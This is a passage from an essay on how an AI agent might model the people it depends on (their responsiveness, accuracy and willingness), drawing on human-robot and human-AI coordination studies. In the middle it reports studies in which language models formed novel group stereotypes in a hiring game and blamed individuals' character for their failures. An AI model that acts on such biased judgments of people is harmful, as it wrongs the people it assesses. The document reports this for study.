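where both probabilities depend on the case. Suppose that Ben is right about 90% of questions on routine supplies and 60% of questions on bed equipment. If two-thirds of the questions concern supplies, his overall figure is the familiar 80%. The agent by itself is right 75% of the time on both. If it always asks Ben, 80% of decisions are right. If it asks him only about supplies, 85% are right, and he gets a third fewer messages.

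*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this idea on photographs with added grain, using three simulated experts. The researchers built the experts from real people's labels and made them somewhat less accurate. The experts' overall accuracies ranged only from 43.2% to 44.5%, so those scores would have given no reason to prefer one. The system still learned to send images to the experts who suited them. It was more accurate than a simple rule that used the classifier's answer when the classifier was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an expert at random.

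Some questions are hard for everyone. *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance* (2016) describes a robot that must find a person in a photograph. Before asking for help, it uses a neural network trained on online workers' answers to predict how likely people in general are to succeed with that image. If the image is too dark or cluttered, the robot can move and take a better one instead of asking. This estimate requires no record of the particular person being asked, and it keeps the agent from blaming one person for getting a question wrong when others would have too.

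A system that hands over the whole decision can also waste what it knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the machine has one piece of information and the person has another. Either of them alone is right half the time, so every rule for choosing between them is too. A system that asks the person for the missing piece and combines it with its own does better. The agent knows how many gloves the ward normally uses, and Ben can find out whether the ward has opened new beds. He would have been more likely to answer correctly if the agent had asked him only whether the ward had opened any beds that week, rather than whether the order was a mistake.

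### The wording of the question

Two user studies with robots suggest that a person's accuracy depends partly on how the robot asks, whereas the robot-helper model treats it as a fixed property of the person. In one study, a toy robot needed help recognising shapes made of blocks, and in the other, a mobile robot needed help working out where it was. The researchers varied which information the robot gave along with its question, choosing from its surroundings, its guess at the answer, its level of uncertainty and its sensor readings. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both studies, and it did better than the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had recommended.

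*Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, a news article, reports an experiment in which interviewers asked witnesses about objects that had not been in the scene they saw. Witnesses' recall accuracy fell by 40% when a human asked the questions, but was unaffected when a small robot read out the same script. An agent that offers its own guess in fluent, friendly messages might still lead people astray, since the human interviewers did so with the same words as the robot.

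Some of Ben's errors may come from how the agent words its questions. If the agent asks Ana careful questions during the day and sends Ben hurried ones near a deadline, the difference in their reliability scores will partly reflect the quality of the questions. Storing each question's wording with its answer would at least let someone check for this.

### Capability profiles

An accuracy score for questions about gloves doesn't measure whether Chloe can deliver a crate of saline. Researchers who study how to divide work between people and robots often use a capability profile instead. The profile lists several of a person's abilities, and each task requires a certain level of each ability. The estimated chance of success is the chance that the person's abilities meet all the task's requirements.

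Suppose that Chloe has carried a 20 kg box up the stairs and has failed with a 40 kg one. If the agent treats every limit between those weights as equally likely, it gives her a 75% chance with a 25 kg box and a 50% chance with a 30 kg box, even though she has never carried either. Each success raises the lower end of the range, and each failure lowers the upper end. A planner can then give the 30 kg box to a porter and keep the 25 kg one for Chloe. The contents of the boxes don't matter, so a record from one kind of delivery also applies to another.

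This works if the agent assigns the tasks and sees whether they succeed. It is harder when the person decides what to do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose partner leaves a bulky object for it to carry. The partner may be unable to lift it, or may have found it more efficient to do something else first.

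Their method represents a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities. After each shared task, the agent simulates how teams with many different lists of capabilities would have done the task, and compares the results with what happened. It gives more weight to lists that reproduce the observed behaviour and uses them to plan the next task, which can be a different one. In simulations, the method recovered hidden capabilities after a few tasks and assigned fewer actions that the partner could not perform.

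People were harder to assess because they rarely follow the single best plan. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants in 225 runs of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and found that their behaviour often differed a great deal from that plan. A method that expects the best plan can mistake an odd but workable choice for an inability. The researchers therefore compared each list of capabilities with a varied set of plausible plans, which substantially improved the estimates. Because the test used recordings, it doesn't show whether people would work better with an agent that used this method.

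Two of the method's assumptions fit the hospital badly. The first is that a capability is either present or absent. That works for lifting a box, but Ben can answer every question and gets a fifth of them wrong. The second is that both partners want the same outcome. An agent that assumed this would mistake Chloe's refusal to drive at night for an inability, and would not consider raising the fee.

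### Two mistakes in four answers

Any of these methods can go wrong when the record is short. Suppose Ben has answered four questions since the agent started work, and two of the answers were wrong. If the agent initially treated every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it now estimates his accuracy at (2 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85, so Ben could plausibly be anything from very unreliable to good. Someone who is right 85% of the time will make at least two mistakes in four answers about 11% of the time. In a department of twenty such people, the agent should expect about two to start this badly.

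The agent can make a better estimate by starting from its experience with other staff. If that experience suggests that people are right about 85% of the time, the agent can give this expectation the weight of 20 earlier answers. After Ben gets two of four answers wrong, the agent's estimate of his accuracy falls to 19/24, or 0.79, which happens to be close to his true accuracy.

The evidence may also be skewed. The agent finds out that Ben was wrong when a ward runs short, but often hears nothing when he was right. If it learns of all his wrong answers but only half of his right ones, his 80% accuracy will look like 67%, however long the record grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that must learn people's accuracy from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases.

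Underestimating a person's reliability does more lasting damage than overestimating it. If the agent overrates someone, it keeps asking them, sees their mistakes and corrects its estimate. But if it underrates them and stops asking, it gets no new evidence that could correct the estimate.

Suppose an agent stops asking a person once their wrong answers catch up with their right ones, which is when an estimate that started from a uniform prior falls to 0.5. For anyone who is right more often than not, the chance of ever reaching that point is twice their error rate. The agent would therefore give up for good on 30% of colleagues who are right 85% of the time, nearly all of them within their first four answers, and on 40% of people as accurate as Ben.

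The lost robot was a clearer case of the same problem. Rosenthal and colleagues ran a version of their algorithm that always followed its current best plan and never took random actions. It started from the assumption that nobody ever answers, so its plan did not include asking, and the robot learned very slowly that people would have helped.

Yet over 10,000 runs, this version averaged a reward of 4.742, against 3.021 for the full learning algorithm, which did explore. A robot that only explored averaged −0.215, and one that knew the true figures from the start averaged 5.577. The researchers still prefer the full algorithm, because the version without exploration earned very little when it happened to choose the path with the less available helper first. But a robot that never asks for help can expect a reward of 5 in this problem whatever the helpers are like, so a robot could lose more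 reward by exploring than by knowing nothing about them. Someone who judged the purchasing agent only by its results might likewise see no reason for it to give Ben another chance.

Similar incentives can produce false beliefs about whole groups. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) argued that people can arrive at stereotypes this way without starting out prejudiced. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had used to study the effect in people. The player fills 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), learns at once whether the hire worked out, and earns a point if it did.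 Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know that.

The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Wu and colleagues measured how much the player concentrated each group in particular classes. The score runs from 0, when every group is spread evenly across the classes, to 2, when each group works in a single class. Random hiring scores about 0.25, because 40 hires are too few for chance to spread them evenly. People scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83.

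The pattern differed from one run to the next, which suggests that these associations did not come from the models' training data, though the age and gender biases that Lerman and Dover found may have. After a Tufa succeeded as a doctor early on, the model hired another Tufa for a similar job, and the pattern continued. Newer and larger models did this more than older and smaller ones from the same family. The models in the study are now old, but that trend gives no reason to expect better models to avoid the problem.

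Every choice in the game had a 90% chance of success, so sticking to a habit did not lower the models' scores. It did harm the Weki applicants who never got to be doctors, but the score did not include that harm. An agent is in much the same position when it needs an answer to a routine question and one person usually provides it.

Wu and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, and neither did raising the temperature setting to make their choices more random. Giving them relevant facts about each applicant, such as age and education, usually helped, though some models still relied on group labels. Telling them to be fair helped only partly. A bonus for variety worked best by far. It was worth 1 point for the first hire from a group in a class of jobs, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the one after, and so on. With that bonus, nearly all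 the models except Google's Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would.

The purchasing agent could use a similar bonus for people it has seldom asked about a given subject. It could also judge Ben by the top of his interval, 0.85, until it has enough answers to narrow the range. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that enforced variety can reduce the number of successes when people really do differ. Ana is more accurate than Ben, so under either rule some of the extra questions to him will produce wrong answers that she would not have given. The agent can limit the harm by asking him questions whose answers it will soon learn anyway, such as whether a delivery has reached the ward.

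## Estimating whether a person is willing

When Chloe turns down a night delivery, she says only "Not tonight." The agent doesn't have to wait for her answer the way it does for Ana's, and her answer can't be wrong in the way Ben's sometimes are. But the agent doesn't learn her reason. She may be ill, have another job on, think the fee is too low, or not care whether the hospital gets its supplies. Each explanation predicts something different about how she will answer the next request, and only the last is about her character.

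Willingness is the hardest part of a reliability model to estimate because records don't show a person's motives. The agent has to infer them from what the person does.

### Hidden traits and visible cues

*How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) separates "krypta", the hidden features that make a person more or less trustworthy, from "manifesta", the observable behaviour that provides cues to them. The hidden features are ability, benevolence and integrity, taken from a model of trust between people in organisational psychology. Ability is skill in a particular area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to whoever is relying on you, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the other party accepts, such as honesty and fairness. Ability affects competence, and all three affect willingness.

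Under this scheme, Chloe's delivery times would be cues to her ability, unpaid favours would be cues to her benevolence, and cancelled trips would count against her integrity. But the researchers note that some authors treat a person's availability as a sign of integrity and others as a sign of benevolence, so a refusal at eleven at night could count against either.

To test the scheme, the researchers recruited 54 people, mostly through their own networks, to play a ten-minute online game. In a supermarket drawn as a grid, two simple software agents, X and Z, repeatedly requested products. The player chose one agent to help, found the product and brought it back. Players could also give up, or lie by pressing "Collected" without having the product. A successful delivery added 10 points to both the player's score and the team's. A lie added 10 to the player's score but took 5 from the team's,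 and giving up took 5 from each.

One group played the plain game, and the researchers changed the conditions for three others so that players would vary in ability, benevolence and integrity. They varied ability by letting one group see every product from a distance. They varied benevolence by asking another to imagine being friends with Agent X, which wrote in a friendlier way, and integrity by telling the last group to imagine a temporary job that paid by personal score. The game logged speed and number of steps as cues to ability, and the share of a player's help that went to X as a cue to benevolence. Lying, giving up and treating the two agents unequally served as cues to integrity. Afterwards the players rated themselves on all three traits.

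Players' overall ratings of themselves correlated moderately with the share of X's requests that they fulfilled (0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 0.7). The correlations for single traits were weaker, at 0.3 between self-rated benevolence and favouring X, and at most 0.2 between self-rated ability and any measure of speed. Players who imagined a friendship with X rated their benevolence towards it at 4.6 out of 7, against 3.6 in the plain game, but they hardly helped it more. The attempt to vary integrity failed, since almost nobody in any group lied or gave up, even though a lie would have earned the player as much as an honest delivery.

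Favouring X correlated much more strongly (0.8) with fulfilling X's requests, but the two measures were nearly the same because the game counted every choice of Z as a rejection of X. A player who never paused and helped both agents equally would have been recorded as rejecting about half of X's requests. Chloe could look unwilling in the same way if she drove for three hospitals and each hospital's agent saw only its own requests.

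The players' choices seem to have depended more on effort. After a pilot with four people, the researchers added a final question about the players' goals, and the other 50 players could tick several answers. Thirty-nine had tried to collect as many products as possible, and 34 to collect them as fast as possible. Some had picked products that were easy to find, because they knew the icon (26) or because the product was close (25). Only two had set out to help X in particular. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that a player's strategy, meaning how the player weighed rewards against effort, mattered most.

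The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one tick-box question and the researchers' interpretation of it, with no statistical test. The game also gave people little reason to be kind to X, and some players said they did not see the agents as teammates. A nurse who has worked with Ana for ten years may well put in extra effort for her. But for a short exchange between a contractor and a piece of software, it is sensible to look first at what the person would give up and gain by helping.

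### What Chloe's refusals show

If people weigh the benefits of a task against its drawbacks, a refusal may show only that the offer was too low. Suppose Chloe gets €50 per delivery and has accepted all 40 of the agent's daytime requests but only 3 of its 10 night requests. A single willingness score of 86% (43 out of 50) would be too low for the day and far too high for the night.

Two explanations fit the night figure equally well. Perhaps €50 usually doesn't make up for the sleep Chloe loses on a night drive, but she would accept 90% of the time for €80. Or perhaps she doesn't much care what the hospital needs at night and accepts 30% of the time whatever the fee. Under both explanations she accepts 30% of the time at €50, so the agent could make a hundred more offers at that fee without learning which is true.

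Offering Chloe €80 would help the agent distinguish between the two explanations. If the agent initially thinks they are equally likely and she accepts, the probability that price is the reason rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A second acceptance raises it to 90%. If she refuses the first €80 offer, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. Even then the agent shouldn't conclude that she is indifferent, because the calculation includes only two possible explanations. She might refuse almost any fee because she has a small child and nobody to look after him at night.

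The agent could also ask Chloe why she said no. She knows the reason and roughly what would change her mind, whereas Ben doesn't know which of his answers are wrong. Like anyone in a negotiation, she has some reason to overstate what it would take to persuade her, so her answer isn't perfect evidence. But asking is quicker than working out the reason from a series of refusals.

### Helpful people and busy people

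Ana and Ben get no fee for answering a question, and the time it takes is harder to spare when they are busy. The robot-helper model of Rosenthal and colleagues gave each person one fixed probability of responding, however busy they were. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) splits that probability into a part that depends on the person and a part that depends on the situation.

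The data came from 140 people who played an IT administrator in a virtual office, walking from room to room to service computers under time pressure that varied from task to task. A mail robot that was new to the building sometimes asked the player to lead it to a room. It asked some players at every encounter and others at only one encounter in five. Across 1,260 requests, players led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, they made a mistake or gave up at once.

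The model they fitted to these data is

P(person helps) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), with f = h − 0.05 − 5.90·b − 8.60·b·ρ

Here h is the person's stable helpfulness, which is 0 for a typical person. Time pressure, b, is the shortest time in which the person could reach their next task, divided by the time they have. The last input, ρ, is the share of the past five encounters at which the robot asked for help. Because ρ appears only in a product with b, frequent requests make no difference to someone with free time and put people off more the busier they are. The fitted values give these chances of getting help:

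| Person | Free time | Just enough time to help, seldom asked | Barely time for own task, seldom asked | Barely time for own task, always asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful than five in six people | 92% | 78% | 46% | 8% |
| Typical | 49% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Less helpful than five in six people | 8% | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

A very helpful person who is rushed and gets a request at every encounter helps 8% of the time, the same rate as an unhelpful person with nothing else to do. An agent that stored only their refusals would treat the two alike, though it could regain the helpful person's cooperation by asking less often.

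When tested on players whose data it had not learned from, the full model correctly predicted whether a player would help 78% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70% without the personal term and to 71% without the situation. A model that always predicted "no help" scored 69%, so each part alone improved accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

The researchers then had 100 new people each play with two robots, one that planned with the full model and one with a reduced version. A robot earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request.

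| Robot's model | Average reward | Requests made | Requests without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and situation | 2.74 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Situation only | 1.87 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Person only | 1.80 | 10.4 | 6.9 |

The robot with the full model did better while bothering people less. However, the robot got exact information from the game about how busy each player was, which the purchasing agent would lack. Nanavati and colleagues report that in early simulations with uncertain information about busyness, the models ranked in the same order but the results were noisier.

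In the model, h is whatever stays constant about a person after allowing for time pressure and frequent requests, which is not the same as kindness. The players' comments suggest that it covers a range of attitudes. One player thought the robot should ask the employees responsible for it, another assumed it was clever enough to know the layout, and a third felt sorry for it because "we've all been the new girl once". Some comments described circumstances that the model left out, such as whether the robot's destination was on the player's way.

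Because the model left things out, the researchers made the robot's estimate of h change more slowly than it would under the standard calculation. This meant the robot needed more refusals before it attributed them to the person. The purchasing agent could take the same precaution with anyone it has only just started asking.

An accurate estimate can also harm the people it rates as most willing. A robot that prefers helpful people will give them more of the work, and Nanavati and colleagues warn that this extra work could fall mostly on women, whom others often expect to be more unselfish. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. The robot would then get somewhat less help, because it would sometimes ask people who are more likely to refuse.

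### What a language model reads into a refusal

The formula accounts for circumstances, but a language model that reads Chloe's messages may assume a motive without considering her circumstances. People often make the same mistake, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), following Lee Ross, defines it as underestimating how much situations affect behavior and overestimating how much dispositions do.

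*Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gave three openly available models short accounts of people who had succeeded or failed, with four possible reasons: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. Each model's score was the sum of the probabilities it gave to effort and ability, minus those it gave to difficulty and luck. The smallest model leaned towards difficulty and luck, and the two larger ones towards effort and ability. In comparisons between men of different races and religions, all three models attributed more of a man's failure to his own effort or ability when the prompt mentioned someone else who had also failed. The models are now old, but the finding is a reason for caution because the purchasing agent compares Ana and Ben every time it decides whom to ask.

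Newer models still differ from people in how they judge responsibility. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to rate, on a four-level scale, how responsible or blameworthy someone in a story was for a bad outcome. They kept only questions on which two psychologists had independently chosen the same level. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the psychologists' rating 58% of the time.

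Yu and colleagues also looked inside five smaller models for the considerations that people use in such judgments. They found the clearest traces of whether the person had acted deliberately and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and changing these traces shifted the models' judgments most consistently. Whether the person had acted freely and whether they could have prevented the outcome had less consistent effects. Excuses usually depend on these last two considerations. If Chloe can't leave her child alone at night, her refusal is deliberate, but she has little choice.

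Once a model has decided that a person has a trait, that judgment can strongly affect what the model does. In Lerman and Dover's study, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, the models' decisions closely followed the traits they read about. About a thousand people made similar decisions for comparison. According to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), the people tended to blend the traits into one general impression, whereas the models weighed each trait separately.

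The effects of age, religion and gender were uneven. Older people often did better, though sometimes worse. Religion mattered most when the decision involved money, and gender mattered only in certain models and scenarios. Sometimes a characteristic helped a person with one model and hurt them with another. In other cases, neither the traits nor the demographic details predicted the decision well. So if the hospital switched to another supplier's model, the agent's view of Chloe could change even though she had done nothing new.

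These simulations leave out the hardest step in Chloe's case, which is inferring her motive. The model was given a description of what each person was like, while the purchasing agent has only Chloe's replies. The decisions also had no consequences, since no borrower repaid or defaulted on a loan. A deployed agent can see the outcomes and correct itself, unless it stops asking and never finds out. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) comes closer to real use, with 324 multi-stage scenarios in which a model's choices affect what it learns and may affect how well its partner performs later.

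A model's conclusions about someone may not guide what it does. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had copies of Llama-3.3-70B make risky decisions in pairs. When people do this, how much responsibility they assign to each other predicts how far they compromise, but the model's judgments of responsibility did not predict its compromises. The study did not pair models with people, but it suggests that anyone checking how the purchasing agent treats Chloe should look at the jobs and fees it offers her, as well as what it says about her when asked. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) looks at behavior using the Trust Game, in which a player shows trust by handing over money that the other player may not return. GPT-4.1's expectations of the other player were close to people's.

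### Recording conduct or attributing character

After ten night requests, the agent could save a note that Chloe "accepted 3 of 10 night deliveries at €50 and all 40 by day", or one that she is "uncooperative about urgent requests". The reasons to prefer the first are mainly practical. It predicts her next answer about a delivery at least as well as the second, she can check it against her own records, and it stays true if the hospital raises the fee. The second leaves out the hour and the fee, so the agent may apply it to an urgent request at noon that she would have accepted.

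A label can also distort decisions that have nothing to do with driving. The agent's notes are text that a language model reads before it acts, much like the descriptions that Lerman and Dover wrote. The models in their study often reacted to such descriptions more strongly than people did. A single word such as "uncooperative" might then outweigh forty completed deliveries. (Whether the label would also wrong Chloe is a separate, moral question.)

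Numbers can mislead in the same way if the agent leaves out the conditions. "Declined 7 requests" records what Chloe did, but without the hour and the fee, a model is likely to attribute the refusals to her rather than to the conditions.

The main objection is that a record is no use for a task the person has never done. Suppose a hospital needs someone to collect blood samples from a clinic on a Sunday, and Chloe has never worked on a Sunday or carried samples. An agent that refuses to generalise about people would have to treat her as a stranger, even though it has fifty of her answers on file. Lasting differences between people are also real and useful, since the personal term raised the accuracy of Nanavati and colleagues' model from 70% to 78%.

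The agent can often generalise from the features of the task instead. The Sunday trip falls outside normal hours, as a night delivery does, but its distance and load are similar to those of a daytime delivery. The agent can therefore reasonably expect Chloe to do the job well but to want more than €50 for it, and it can make a better offer without judging her character. The 78% figure does not show that a general trait would help here, because the personal term summarised how people answered one kind of request in one game, and nobody tested whether it predicted their answers to any other kind.

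Some questions do seem to be about character, such as whether Chloe would admit to leaving the samples in a hot van for two hours. A good estimate of her honesty would help answer this better than her acceptance rate and delivery times, which don't help at all, but the agent would have very little evidence for one. Hardly anyone lied in the supermarket game, so the researchers could not tell whether their cues to integrity worked. Couriers who lie about a delivery are also seldom found out. The hospital would do better to put a temperature logger in the box, which would work with any courier.

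## The argument that agents should model the people they depend on

An agent can estimate, at least roughly, how soon Ana replies, how often Ben is right and what fee would get Chloe out at night. Whether it should do so is another matter. The argument in favour has four premises:

1. An agent that depends on a person has to act on some assumption about that person.
2. An assumption that fits the person serves the task, and often the person too.
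3. An estimate of the individual fits better than a default for people in general.
4. The gain from the better fit exceeds the cost of making and keeping the estimate.

The first two premises support only using the same sensible default for everyone. The argument needs the third premise to justify separate estimates for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the fourth to show that those estimates are worth the effort.

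### Every agent assumes something

A developer who tells the purchasing agent to wait five minutes for an answer assumes that whoever is asked will reply within that time, which is a poor assumption for Ana.

Even a rule like "Place no large order without approval" requires some assumption about the approver. The rule applies however slow or careless the approver is, but the agent still has to decide when to ask, and if it asks too late, the ward runs out of gloves while the order waits. The premise therefore holds, but it proves little, because an assumption built into the software isn't about anyone in particular, and Ana has less reason to object to it than to a file about her.

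### What a better assumption is worth

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the second premise in a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game that Tisnikar and colleagues later used. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At the time, game-playing agents often trained by playing copies of themselves. That works in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner may aim for an outcome worth 8 and get 1 when the partner does something else.

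The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a program that imitated human play, and they trained an agent to cooperate with it. They used the other half to build a second imitator to stand in for a person during tests. Agents trained only with other agents did far worse with this stand-in than with each other, while the agent trained with the first imitator did much better.

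Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained on human play beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around an awkward partner. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the agents trained without human data kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way, while the agent trained on human play could lead or follow.

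A wrong model can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that chose its moves using a model of its partner, a program that imitated human players. The planner did well when it had an exact model of that program, but it got stuck in loops when its model was a second imitator, built from different recordings of the same kind of play.

The researchers also considered whether the agent had become more robust by training with an erratic partner rather than by learning about people. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that training in enough different kitchens might recover most of the lost performance. A 2025 study by Jha and colleagues partly supports that. It found that an agent trained only with itself, but in many different kitchens, could cooperate well with people it had never met. Either way, the imitator in the 2019 study was a model of how people in general play, so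 its success doesn't show that an agent needs an estimate of each person.

### Who gets the gain

Both players in Overcooked share the score, so whatever helps the team helps the person. But an employer may keep the whole gain from a better estimate of a worker. Suppose the agent would have offered Chloe €80 for a night delivery, but learns from her past answers that she usually accepts €65. With this more accurate estimate, the hospital saves €15 on each trip and Chloe earns €15 less.

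Other estimates spare people trouble. In Nanavati and colleagues' office game, the robot with the fullest model of its partner also made the fewest unsuccessful requests. Ana and the hospital both benefit if the agent stops sending her questions she can't answer in time. The second premise fails for estimates of how little a person will accept, but it is fairly safe for estimates of whom to ask and when, because there the two sides want much the same thing.

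### Adapting to an unfamiliar partner

More recent agents try to work out during the game what sort of partner they have. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives the most direct test of whether this beats a good default. Its agent first sorts recorded games between AI players into a few styles of play. During a new game, it uses each style to predict its partner's next action, gives more weight to the styles that predict well, and plays the response it has learned for the style with the most weight.

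People change their approach, so after every update the agent also takes a small share of the total weight and divides it equally among the styles. Suppose the purchasing agent has two descriptions of Ana that it first considers equally likely. In one she answers 90% of messages the same day, and in the other 30%. She answers 20 in a row, then moves to a different shift and stops. With ordinary updating, the agent favours the second description only after 12 unanswered messages. If it also redistributes 5% of the weight after each update, it does so after two.

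In the test with real people, 119 participants each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other agents, which had trained with varied partners but did not identify their partner's style. Participants also rated the adaptive agent more trustworthy and easier to work with than the simpler of those two.

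The adaptive agent did worse than the simpler one in one kitchen when its partners were simulated. The simpler agent scored between 50 and 79 points there, depending on which partners it had trained with, and the adaptive agent scored between 34 and 57. The researchers attribute the adaptive agent's lower scores to its training with many unhelpful partners, which gave it few successes to learn from. The kitchen divides the work so that neither player can serve a dish alone. The hospital's approval rule creates the same kind of dependence, so the poor result matters for that case.

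An agent can also learn to estimate a partner's skill without being designed to. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent in many kitchens with six AI partners, including clumsy versions saved early in their training. The agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. The researchers could then read the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and more accurately as a game went on. In one situation, the agent let a skilled partner help fill the nearest pot, but with a clumsy partner it filled another pot itself so that at least one soup got made.

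Those partners were simulated, but 73 real people also played with this agent and five others in two kitchens. This agent scored highest, and participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. Its estimates of their skill loosely matched the experience they reported. The agent's success doesn't depend only on such estimates, since the varied kitchens helped too, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the prediction task improves cooperation.

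*CooT* (2025) describes a third agent, which adapts by reading the record of earlier rounds with the same partner. In a study, 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent. Half chose the CooT agent as their favourite, and many commented that it improved over the rounds.

These studies give the third premise reasonable but limited support. The participants played a cooking game for a few minutes at a time, and the agents mostly estimated their style and skill. None of the studies tested whether an agent should remember a colleague from one month to the next. They support paying attention to the person during a task more than keeping a permanent profile.

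### Doing without a profile

The agents in these games had to infer what their partners were like from how they moved. An office agent can instead ask people, read a shared calendar, use declared working hours, keep a list of backup contacts, or choose a default action that someone can reverse. How well these options work depends on which part of a person's reliability is in doubt.

| Alternative | Ana: right but slow | Ben: quick but sometimes wrong | Chloe: sometimes declines |
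|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | She can say that she reads messages after five | He doesn't know which of his answers are wrong | She can name her fee for a night drive |
| Shared calendar | Shows when she is busy, if she keeps it current | Little help, since he already replies | Shows when she has other jobs, which she may prefer to keep private |
| Declared hours | Enough for timing routine questions | Little help | Rules out many hopeless requests |
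| Backup contact | Ben can take urgent questions | Ana can check important answers | A second courier can take the job |
| Reversible default | Order now and cancel if she objects | Makes a wrong answer cheaper to correct | Book a daytime delivery early and cancel it if the ward doesn't need it |

Being able to ask a second person can help an agent more than accurate estimates of each person's reliability. In the earlier example with a one-hour deadline, Ana has a 40% chance of answering in time and her answers are right 95% of the time. For Ben, the figures are 90% and 80%. An agent that had these figures but could ask only one person would choose Ben and get a correct answer 72% of the time. An agent without the figures could ask both and pick an answer at random if both replied. It would get a correct answer 78.5% of the time, assuming Ana and Ben respond independently. Knowing to prefer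 Ana's answer when both reply would raise that only to 81.2%.

The result changes when the agent can wait a whole day. Asking both people and picking one answer at random then gives a correct answer 87% of the time, which is worse than asking Ana alone (90%). Asking both and preferring Ana's answer gives 94%. Nearly everyone replies within a day, so what matters is whose answer to believe, and a calendar doesn't show that.

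Asking both people interrupts two of them to get one answer. The alternatives to a profile also aren't always more private. Ana's calendar may contain a medical appointment, while a log of when she answered the agent's messages contains only those times. But for responsiveness, a few declared facts and a backup will usually work nearly as well as a profile, and for willingness, the agent can usually just ask. The third premise is strongest for competence, because people can't report mistakes they don't know they've made.

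### Adding up the cost

The fourth premise relies on comparing the gains with the drawbacks, but these may fall on different people. In the earlier example of the substitute gloves, the agent could plan better if it knew where Ana was. The hospital would benefit, while Ana would have software tracking her around the building, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

The case for modeling people doesn't require an exact failure rate if the danger is great enough and the intrusion small enough. Cars that share the driving with a person come closest to meeting both conditions.

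### A car that checks its driver

Many new cars can steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. UN Regulation No. 157 covers a more advanced type, the automated lane keeping system, which lets drivers stop driving if they can take over when the car signals them to. According to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane. The later version allows up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

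Under the regulation, the driver counts as unavailable unless the car has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or the use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it hasn't, or if it can't monitor two signs, it must warn the driver immediately. The car must ask the driver to take over if the warning continues for 15 seconds, or if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must wait at least another 10 seconds, barring a severe fault, before it begins to bring itself to a stop. At the slowest pace the rules allow, a car travelling at 130 km/h would cover about two kilometres between the driver's last sign of availability and the start of that manoeuvre.

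All of this concerns responsiveness. The car doesn't estimate how well the person would drive.

In the European Union, ordinary cars must also warn sleepy drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the threshold at level 8 on a nine-level sleepiness scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The warning system detects sleepiness from cues such as fewer small steering corrections, more large and sudden ones, and drifting within the lane. A system can pass if it detects more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% in tests on an open road, so it may miss more than half. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms.

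The *Annexes* to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023 set limits on how long a driver can be distracted before the car must warn them. At 50 km/h or more, the limit is 3.5 seconds of looking down, for example at a phone in their lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, it is 6 seconds. Either limit can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions, such as when the camera can't see the face well. All new cars and vans have needed this system since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

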